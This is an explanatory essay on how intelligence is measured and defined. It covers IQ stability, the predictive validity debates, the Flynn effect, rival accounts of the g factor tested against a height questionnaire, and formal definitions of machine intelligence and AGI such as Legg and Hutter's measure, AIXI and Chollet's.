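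The longest records come from Scotland, where schools tested children at the age of 11. When researchers retested some of them later in life, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.67 after 59 years and 0.54 after 79 years. At a correlation of 0.54, nearly a third of pairs of people would have switched order between the two tests, compared with half if the scores were unrelated. So a child's score before the Second World War partly predicted how that person would compare with others of the same age at 90.

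People's ranking can stay steady while everyone's abilities change. Reasoning and speed usually decline after early adulthood, while vocabulary and knowledge keep growing until late in life. An average person has an IQ of 100 at both 25 and 75 because the score compares them with people their own age.

### What the scores predict

Fradera (2018) summarises the sceptics' view with the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that measurable intelligence is "simply what the tests of intelligence test". If the sceptics were right, IQ scores would predict little except scores on other such tests.

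Intelligence tests predict how people fare at school. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies with 80,145 pupils. School achievement had an average correlation of 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation. Together, intelligence and motivation accounted for only about 24% of the differences in achievement between pupils. Strenze (2007) reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of their later education, occupation and income, though not an overwhelmingly better one than their school grades or their parents' social position.

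Some of the connection between IQ and schooling exists because schooling raises IQ scores. Clearer Thinking, a website with online tools about reasoning, cites a meta-analysis in which each extra year of school raised scores by 1 to 5 points. In its own data on 3,205 people, IQ had a correlation of only 0.04 with college grades. The correlation may be low partly because college students are more alike in IQ than people in general, so IQ can explain less of the variation in their grades. Researchers call this range restriction, and it is central to a dispute about IQ and work.

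For years the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Researchers had observed much lower correlations, which Schmidt and Hunter corrected upwards, partly because supervisors' ratings contain errors and partly because employees' test scores vary less than applicants'. The second correction can be large. If the standard deviation of employees' scores is two-thirds that of applicants' scores, the usual formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.43.

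Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accept the formula but argue that researchers had applied it to the wrong studies. Researchers had estimated range restriction from studies in which employers tested applicants, often used the test to decide whom to hire, and then followed those they hired. But in about 80% of studies, researchers had tested existing employees, who had rarely been hired through that test and whose scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Without the excessive corrections, the estimate fell to 0.31, below structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40).

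Much of the older data was also more than fifty years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. That person would be the better worker about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60% with 0.31, and 57% with 0.22, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

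Some researchers dispute the lower figures. Ones and Viswesvaran defend the corrections that Sackett and colleagues reject in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, and both later co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, object to relying on supervisors' ratings. In studies they cite, reasoning tests had corrected correlations of 0.17 to 0.31 with such ratings and 0.43 to 0.62 with performance in simulated work tasks. In the US armed forces, where examiners watched people carry out parts of their job, the correlation was 0.44 for a general test and 0.55 for combinations of tests chosen for the job.

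The two sides are partly measuring different things. In the data that Cucina and Hayes present, supervisors' ratings and results in work simulations had a correlation of only 0.20 before correction. "Job performance", like "strength", covers many things, and IQ scores predict how skillfully people do a task much better than they predict how supervisors rate them. A simulation can resemble a test, which might raise its correlation with IQ, but the military results are harder to explain that way.

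Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, think the correlation really has fallen. They compared 649 results from four periods and found a steep drop even before correction, which they attribute to education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for any one job have become more alike. If that is right, 0.51 and 0.22 could both be roughly correct for their own time.

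People who score higher on intelligence tests when young also tend to live longer. *Intelligence in youth and all-cause mortality* (Calvin et al., 2011) combined 16 studies of more than a million people who had taken a test when young. Over the following decades, each extra 15 points went with a 24% lower risk of death. The link was weaker once education was taken into account, so intelligence may protect people partly by helping them get more schooling and safer jobs. Nobody designed the tests to predict who would die, so the link is hard to explain if they measure only skill at taking tests.

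### Where the scale shifts

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after political scientist James Flynn. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Pietschnig and Voracek collected results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 0.28 points a year. Over fifty years that comes to 14 points, so a person who was average in 1950 would score about 86 by the standards of 2000.

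It is hard to believe that the average adult of 1950 was that far behind in everyday life. Publishers deal with rising scores by periodically testing a new norming sample and setting its average to 100 again. The scores still rank people within a generation, but they provide no fixed point for comparing generations because IQ has no constant unit. Historians know how much heights rose during the same century because a centimetre in an old army record is the same as a centimetre now.

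Genes can't have changed fast enough to explain the rise in scores. Scores have since fallen in some countries, and in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall between brothers in the same Norwegian families. The scores therefore changed because of something about how people lived or learned.

Practice raises scores much faster. In *Retesting in selection* (2007), Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues found that people who took a test of mental ability a second time gained about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points, and that coaching made the gain larger. Few people would say that taking the same test twice had made someone more intelligent. Measuring a person's height does not change it, but taking a mental test can raise the person's next score because the questions are no longer new. This is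 a reason to compare only people who have had similar amounts of practice.

Tests may also work differently in different groups. Suppose some questions use words that people in one region rarely hear, so everyone there gets five fewer right than equally able people elsewhere. Taking the same five points from everyone doesn't change their order or any of the correlations, so within the region the test still yields a *g* factor and still predicts who does well at the local school. But comparing their scores with those of people elsewhere would make them look less able than they are.

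For this reason, finding *g* all over the world isn't enough to rank countries by intelligence. Warne and Burningham say so in a passage annotated on Hypothesis (2019). Researchers would first have to establish measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. They can check each question by taking people who do equally well on the rest of the test and seeing whether their results on that question differ by group. But this check can't detect a bias that makes every question harder for one group by the same amount, because the rest of the test is equally biased.

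Invariance can fail between generations as well as between places. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues compared older and newer results in five sets of data and found that the gains differed between subtests in ways that a rise in the underlying abilities alone could not produce. Pietschnig and Voracek also found that scores rose about twice as fast on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems as on tests of knowledge. So at least part of the Flynn effect is a change in how people deal with particular kinds of question, and nobody knows how many of the 14 points that change explains.

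## What a common factor proves: height by questionnaire and rival accounts of g

Nobody can directly check whether *g* matches anything in people's heads, but psychologists can try the same methods on a quantity they can measure directly. Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, have done this with height.

### Measuring height without a tape measure

In the researchers' questionnaire, the Height Inventory, people rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) without being asked how tall they are. *HeightInventory*, a page documenting the data, lists the statements in English. Tall people should agree with half of them, such as "Ordinary beds are too short for me", and short people with the other half, such as "I could play a dwarf" and a statement about having enough legroom on a bus. The scoring reverses the ratings for the second half, so a higher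 total should mean a taller person. Karel Rečka collected answers from 1,479 men and 3,406 women, who also reported their height in centimetres.

*Researching response-scale format effects in questionnaires* (Cígler, Ježek and Rečka, 2024) reports a correlation of about 0.87 between the totals and reported height. Cígler (2019), describing an online version, gives 0.86 for men and 0.89 for women. In *Estimating body height using an inventory?* (2024), a user who is 193 cm tall reports an estimate of 189 cm, with a 95% margin from 182 to 197 cm. A stadiometer is far more precise, but the questionnaire clearly measures height, because being tall causes problems such as beds that are too short and door frames that are too low.

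So a common factor can reflect a real quantity, though the scores can still be biased. Cígler found that the statistical model did not work the same way for men and women, so their scores are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that people judge height against others of their own sex. One of the questionnaire's statements is about hearing remarks on how tall you are, and a woman of 178 cm probably hears more of them than a man of the same height. The questionnaire can rank people well within each sex and still mislead anyone comparing a man with a woman. IQ tests carry the same risk when researchers compare countries or generations.

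The scores were also more consistent than accurate. Among men, their reliability was 0.93, but they shared only 77% of their variance with height. Among women, the figures were 0.96 and 82%. About 15% of the variance was therefore neither height nor random error. Some of this may come from answering habits, such as a preference for extreme options. Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026), in *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, gave 846 people versions of the questionnaire with two, six and ten possible answers. Reliability was higher with six or ten options than with two, but the scores did not correlate more strongly with height. Part of an intelligence test's reliability could similarly come from lasting differences in patience or familiarity with puzzles.

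Factor analysis even gave the wrong number of factors. With one factor, a common index of misfit was 0.129, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. With two, it fell to 0.040, and the factors roughly separated the "tall" statements from the "short" ones. A psychologist who had only the answers might have concluded that tallness and shortness are separate traits, correlated at 0.63 among men and 0.74 among women. When Cígler and colleagues added people's reported heights to the model, the correlation between the two factors fell to 0.15 among men and −0.20 among women, and little of either factor remained. Height accounted for most of what the factors had in common, but the researchers needed an independent measurement of height to discover this.

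### A common factor without a common cause

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show the opposite case, in which a general factor appears although no single factor affects every test. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he invented ten "tests" whose scores came from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw all the dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys, added up the scores and calculated the correlations between tests.

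Spearman used a statistical check that should come out at 1 when a general factor is present. Thomson's dice-generated scores averaged 1.04 on this check and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not tell a general factor from a set of overlapping smaller ones, not that general ability was a fiction.

Thomson had chosen by hand which dice each test used, and Spearman objected to this. In later versions of the model, chance makes the choice. Suppose the mind has a very large number *N* of independent elements, each of which varies between people with a variance of 1, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. Then:

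1. A test that draws on a share *p* of the elements adds up *pN* of them, so its scores have a variance of *pN*. A test that draws on a share *q* has a variance of *qN*.
2. If chance picks the elements for each test separately, about *pqN* of them end up in both tests. Each of these adds 1 to the covariance, which is therefore *pqN*.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, or *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*), which simplifies to √(*pq*).

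If three tests draw on shares of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, their correlations are:

- first and second: √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56
- first and third: √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48
- second and third: √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42

These are exactly the correlations that the one-factor model gave for tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each loading is the square root of a share. A researcher who has only the correlations cannot know which model produced them, even with data from more people. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

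Intelligence could still be real in one sense under Thomson's model, as the total of all a person's elements, including those that a given test ignores. This total has a variance of *N* and a covariance of *pN* with a test that draws on a share *p*, so the two correlate at √*p*. For the three tests above, that gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 again. The total therefore correlates with the tests just as *g* is supposed to, and people could differ in it as definitely as they differ in height, which is the sum of the lengths of the legs, trunk and head.

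The total doesn't cause the scores. If an illness damaged only elements that the first test never uses, the total would fall but the score on that test would stay the same.

### Whether a general factor is inevitable

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made reification one of his main charges against intelligence testing. He noted that positive correlations are easy to find. As he got older, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle all went up. A factor analysis of these figures would find a strong common factor, but nobody would look for a real thing behind it.

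Gould also stressed that researchers can describe the same correlations equally well with several separate abilities instead of a general factor, just as rotating the grid on a map doesn't change where the towns are. Defenders of *g* reply that the separate abilities are usually correlated too, so analysing those correlations produces a general factor again.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this reply proves very little. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, algebra alone guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. The same is true of correlations between broader abilities. Shalizi had a computer make up sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, compared with 46% for real mental tests in non-Western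 countries, so a percentage of that size is not impressive by itself.

But the made-up correlations failed a stricter check, which requires each correlation to equal the product of the two tests' loadings. For one pair in Shalizi's first example, that product was 0.52 but the actual correlation was 0.24. Spearman's school data came much closer to meeting this requirement, so they showed more than just positive correlations.

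Shalizi's second simulation passed the stricter check too. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and let 11 tests draw on them more or less at random, as in Thomson's model. One factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject a one-factor explanation. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random draws, one factor described 29% of the variance on average.

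Shalizi admits that his model's simulated scores fit a single factor too well, because real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulation passed. Purely random sampling is therefore as wrong about real tests as Spearman's original theory was. A working version would need clustered elements, so that two verbal tests share more of them than a verbal and a spatial test do.

Shalizi had suggested that tests correlate because psychologists build new tests to agree with old ones. In the best-known reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blogger called Dalliard cites tests whose designers rejected *g* or took no interest in it. The Cognitive Assessment System, for example, was based on a theory that intelligence consists of four separate processes, but its general factor matched that of a conventional set of tests. When the same people took three other sets, totalling 42 tests, all 861 pairwise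 correlations were positive, including those between tests by different designers. This is good evidence that the correlations come from the people tested and not from how psychologists choose their tests.

The near-perfect agreement between general factors from different sets of tests is evidence against the sets drawing on separate pools of elements, but not evidence of a single cause. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues found that *g* from three sets correlated at 0.99 or more. Dalliard argues that if Thomson's model were right, different sets would draw on different elements and so give different general factors. But the formula √(*pq*) applies to any two tests whose elements are drawn at random from the same pool, whoever designed them. Two sets drawn from one pool would therefore give perfectly correlated general factors once the specific parts of the tests were removed, just as they would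 if *g* were a single cause.

Dalliard also cites evidence that *g* is partly inherited. Shalizi had already argued that a sum of partly inherited traits is itself partly inherited. Height and blood fat levels both have a genetic component, so their sum does too, but nobody would think that sum was a real property of the body.

A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *g, a statistical myth* noticed that Shalizi and Dalliard were largely arguing about different claims. Shalizi denies that the correlations show a single cause, while Dalliard is mainly defending a single scale on which people can be ranked. Both could be right, as Shalizi's own example of factor analysis shows. He analysed ten features of cars, such as weight, length, price and horsepower, and found that the leading factor amounted to the car's size. Another commenter took this as a point in favour of *g*, since the size of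 a car is real. Size is real as a summary of these features, but it is not a separate thing in the car that makes it both long and heavy.

Thomson himself came close to this position. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, quotes him as saying in 1950 that the quarrel would disappear if psychologists admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. Thomson left that passage out of the next edition of his book.

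Tredoux sides with Spearman. He argues that Thomson tacitly assumed general ability from the start, because every element has to be able to help with any test, which makes it a small piece of general ability. He adds that if reifying one unseen *g* is a mistake, reifying thousands of unseen elements is no better. He also doubts that a mind could work this way. Hard problems usually need steps in a certain order, so something has to coordinate which elements work on what, and that coordination might be a large part of general intelligence.

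These are fair objections to Thomson's elements as a theory of the mind. But the correlations still don't prove a single cause, because Thomson's model only has to be possible to show that they could arise without one.

### Abilities that help or limit one another

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation for the correlations, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which gives her practice in reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

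A small example shows how this produces correlations. Suppose two abilities would reach levels *K* and *L* if each grew alone, and that *K* and *L* are uncorrelated across children and each have a variance of 1. When the abilities grow together, the first settles at *K* plus 0.3 times the second, and the second settles at *L* plus 0.3 times the first. Solving these two equations, the first ability is proportional to *K* + 0.3*L* and the second to *L* + 0.3*K*. Each of these sums has a variance of 1 + 0.3², or 1.09, and their covariance is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. The correlation between the abilities is therefore 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, even though *K* and *L* are uncorrelated.

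Process overlap, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, resembles Thomson's model. In this model, nearly every mental test needs some general processes, such as keeping attention on the task and holding information in mind, as well as skills particular to words, shapes or numbers. Thomson's elements add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but these processes and skills can't replace one another, so a weak general process limits performance on almost every test.

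Suppose someone stays attentive on 60% of puzzles and has the necessary skill for 90% of verbal puzzles and 90% of spatial ones. If solving a puzzle takes both attention and skill, and the two are independent, they solve 54% of each kind. Perfecting their verbal skill would raise their verbal score only to 60%, while raising their attention to 90% would raise both scores to 81%. If people differ in attention, those with more of it will therefore tend to do better on both kinds of puzzle, and the two scores will correlate.

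The correlations could also come from outside the mind. Shalizi imagines that verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability are completely separate, with different genes and different parts of the brain. They could still correlate if good food, health and schooling improved all three. The factor at the top of a layered model would then measure how favourable someone's childhood was. The strengths of different muscles correlate for a similar reason.

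### What could separate these accounts

More correlations between test scores will not show which of these accounts is right, because all of them were designed to produce the same correlations. But the accounts differ in other predictions that researchers could test.

| Account | Why scores correlate | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | People differ in a single property that affects every test | Correlations nearly vanish among people who are equal in some independently measured property |
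| Sampled elements | Tests draw on some of the same elements | Damage to an identified element lowers scores only on the tests that use it |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Teaching one ability leads to later growth in others |
| Process overlap | Weak attention or working memory limits many kinds of test | Correlations shrink when tests make few demands on attention and working memory |

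For the Height Inventory, researchers could carry out the check in the first row, because height is the independently measured property. Nobody has found a property that does the same for *g*. One candidate is brain size, which Tredoux says correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults. Two tests with *g* loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate with each other at 0.56. If brain size is related to them only through *g*, it correlates with them at 0.32 and 0.28. Comparing only people with equally large brains would then lower the correlation between the tests to about 0.52, so brain size leaves nearly all of it unexplained.

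Brain injuries provide some evidence about separate elements, since Shalizi notes that they have revealed many highly specific links between abilities that factor analysis never predicted. But a supporter of *g* can accept this, because the layered models also contain narrow abilities that an injury might damage individually. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to show that the elements they identify explain the correlations between tests, not just unusual patterns in a few patients.

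Mutualism has some direct support. In a 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, teenagers and young adults took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice. Higher initial scores on either test predicted larger gains on the other. Mutualism predicts this pattern more naturally than a single fixed cause does. But the study was observational, so something else, such as a demanding school, might have caused both gains. Teaching vocabulary to a randomly chosen group and then testing everyone's reasoning would be more convincing.

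As for process overlap, Shalizi agrees that working memory is the part of ordinary cognitive psychology most closely connected with *g*. Someone who believes in a single cause could say that working memory is good because *g* is high. To find out which one influences the other, researchers would need to change the demands on working memory while keeping the rest of the test the same.

Several accounts might also be partly true, since a child's abilities could help one another grow and also depend on the same schooling.

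### What realism about *g* requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures causes the differences in scores. Height easily meets this condition. Thomson's total would fail it, because the elements cause the differences and the total is only their sum. By this standard, someone who calls *g* the cause of good test scores has to reject Thomson's model, even though it fits the same correlations as a model with *g* as the cause.

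The same three psychologists argued in 2003 that data on many people, each tested once, support claims only about differences between people and do not show that the same factor is at work within one person. If a woman took a set of tests every day for a year, her memory might rise and fall with how well she slept, while her speed depended on how much coffee she drank and her vocabulary hardly changed. Her own scores might then show no general factor, even though comparing her with a thousand other people would produce one. The fact that *g* describes how people differ therefore does not justify saying that she solved a particular puzzle because of her *g*. Testing the same people repeatedly could show whether each person's abilities also rise and fall together.

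With height, comparing different people and following one person over time give evidence that agrees. Tall people bump their heads more than short people, and a boy bumps his head more as he grows.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Joel Michell, who doubts that mental attributes are quantities, could accept every argument for a single cause and still doubt that the cause is a quantity, because something can have ordered degrees without being one. He thinks psychologists should find out whether an attribute is a quantity before they build instruments to measure it, and that they usually skip this first step.

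He blames this partly on S. S. Stevens, who defined measurement as giving numbers to things according to a rule. Under that definition, any scoring system measures something, so nobody has to ask whether the attribute behind it has equal steps. Stevens wrote after a British scientific committee had spent much of the 1930s arguing over whether psychologists could measure sensations.

Michell's question has an answer in principle, even though nobody can lay two minds end to end. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for additive structure using only order. Suppose a person's chance of solving a puzzle depends on their ability minus the puzzle's difficulty, with both in the same units. If Ann does better on medium puzzles than Ben does on easy ones, and Ben does better on hard puzzles than Cy does on medium ones, then Ann has to do better on hard puzzles than Cy does on easy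 ones. This follows from adding the two inequalities. But imagine that their success rates look like this:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Ben | 65% | 45% | 30% |
| Cy | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Ann, Ben and Cy rank in that order on every kind of puzzle. Both conditions are also met, since 70 is more than 65 and 30 is more than 25. But Ann solves only 40% of the hard puzzles while Cy solves 50% of the easy ones, and no choice of units for ability and difficulty can produce these results. If real tests kept giving results like this, beyond what chance would explain, people's abilities on those puzzles would have an order but not amounts in this additive sense. Passing many such checks would be evidence that ability is a quantity.

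Thomson's model might suit Michell better than a single cause would. If intelligence were the number of equally important elements that work well in a person's mind, it would be a count, with a true zero and meaningful ratios. But nobody has found any elements to count, and Tredoux quotes Thomson as saying that their equal importance was probably just a mathematical convenience.

The Height Inventory has also been used to test this kind of scaling, in a short version with 11 statements (Rusiňák, 2024, *Comparison of the Item Parameters*). Rusiňák first placed the statements on a scale with the Rasch model, in which the chance that someone agrees with a statement depends only on the difference between the person's position on the scale and the statement's. He then had people compare the statements in pairs and used a different model to place the statements again. The two sets of positions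 correlated at 0.95 for men and 0.90 for women.

That is encouraging, but two measures can correlate highly even when their steps are unequal, as the readings of mercury and water thermometers did, at 0.96. A better check for height is to plot the questionnaire totals against centimetres. Cígler and colleagues found that the points lie almost on a straight line, so equal steps in the total are roughly equal steps in height. Psychologists can't draw this graph for IQ because they have no equivalent of centimetres to plot the scores against.

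## Precise definitions of machine intelligence and AGI, and what they cost

Psychologists began measuring intelligence without first agreeing on a definition. Some computer scientists have instead defined it precisely first, then looked for a way to measure it. That answers the complaint that "intelligence" has no precise meaning. But anyone who writes such a definition has to settle questions that the everyday word leaves open, and two people who settle them differently can rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

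### Success in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence in words as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, its best plan is to guess one every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

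They then turn the words into a formula:

intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

- *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
- *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe.

The factor 2⁻ᴷ makes simple environments count far more than complicated ones, because an environment's weight halves with each additional bit in its program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

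By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It plays chess extremely well, but the program that describes chess is long, so chess gets a tiny weight, and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. This ranking fits the ordinary idea of general intelligence. They note that if someone changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

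Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best one. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, and then 58. Someone who answers 58 has fitted the data just as well but gets no mark. Legg and Hutter conclude that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, so a good measure should on average reward it.

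*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Someone can agree that 10 is the better guess and still doubt that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one, such as a hospital.

### Why nobody can calculate it

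To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time without finishing, and no general method can tell whether such a program will ever stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that an endless calculation would get closer and closer to the right answer. They concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and using the results to estimate the measure.

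Legg and Hutter don't think a definition also has to be a test, and they give randomness as an example. A sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. But if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

Legg and Hutter's measure can't be computed exactly, just as nobody could build the perfect heat engine behind William Thomson's temperature scale. But Thomson's scale did not depend on any particular material, while Legg and Hutter's measure depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies with the language.

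### A ranking that depends on the programming language

A language with a built-in command for chess could describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. To see what this can do to a ranking, suppose there are only two environments, in which two agents earn these rewards:

| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.9 |

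In one language, the shortest program for the first environment has 1 bit and the shortest for the second has 3, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. The scores are then:

- X: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475
- Y: 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2625

In another language the lengths are the other way round, which swaps the weights:

- X: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125
- Y: 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.4875

X is clearly more intelligent in the first language and Y in the second, although both agents behave exactly as before.

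A theorem limits the effect of switching languages. Any program in one language will run in another if a translator comes with it, so switching can lengthen the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a translator of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that switching languages could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected switching between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

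Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly a poor choice can turn out. They studied AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had designed and that gets the highest possible score on the measure. AIXI considers every environment that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. One of their results works like this:

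1. Take an environment in which the first action decides everything. The action that AIXI would take brings no reward ever, and any other action brings the full reward.
2. Choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total.
3. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

They also proved that for almost any program, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it close to the maximum score. AIXI also behaves foolishly if it uses a bad language for its calculations. If the language makes it seem very likely that departing from some fixed routine will end all rewards forever, AIXI will stick to the routine as long as it expects some reward from it, and so never discover that departing is safe. In a game of predicting zeros and ones, it could keep following a routine that gets a third of them right, when tossing a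 coin would get half.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these results unnatural. The weights these languages produce look as absurd as a measure of size that gives height 99.7% of the weight so that a car comes out smaller than a person. But people can reject that measure because they have a rough idea of what matters for size, whereas nobody has found a definition of "natural" that would rule out the bad languages. Requiring a language to have a short translator to some trusted language still leaves someone to choose the trusted language.

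Dominance doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all the environments a computer can describe. For any agent, one can invent an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for doing anything else. A lorry dominates a person only on a short list of features, but Legg and Hutter wanted to include every environment, so no ranking of two agents holds for every choice of weights.

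### Efficiency at learning

Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score nearly as well as AIXI by following a stored list of the moves AIXI would make, provided the list is long enough. Such an agent would never learn anything, so many people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

Some definitions therefore measure efficiency. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of AI, starts from Legg and Hutter's idea but suggests dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. If two agents achieve the same amount and one needs far more resources, the other seems more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had rejected this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain.

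The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He controls for knowledge and practice because developers could otherwise produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

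Chollet also accounts for how far the final test differs from the practice. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and is then tested on −0.1, which is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit the practice, "true if above zero", gets this wrong. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet measures this difficulty as the share of a successful program that someone would still have to write if they had only the shortest program for the practice. If the successful program takes 100 bits and 40 of them are new, the difficulty is 0.4. This calculation also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can do it exactly for real tasks.

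Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks intelligence has to be relative to a range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. If people took many physical tests, their scores would probably correlate, and the common factor would be fitness. But the fittest person could not survive on Venus, and human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

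Chollet's definition requires someone to decide how much each task is worth, a choice he calls subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. For a fair comparison, a test should also assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet designed a benchmark on these principles called ARC, a fixed set of puzzles with a scoring rule. He claims that his definition is useful, but not that it is the one true definition.

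*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge might learn a new card game more slowly than a teenager, but most people would trust her more with a difficult legal case.

### Ten abilities out of ten

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, aimed at something people could apply straight away. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They took their list of abilities from the layered model that psychologists built by analysing people's test scores, and made each of ten abilities worth ten points:

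| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

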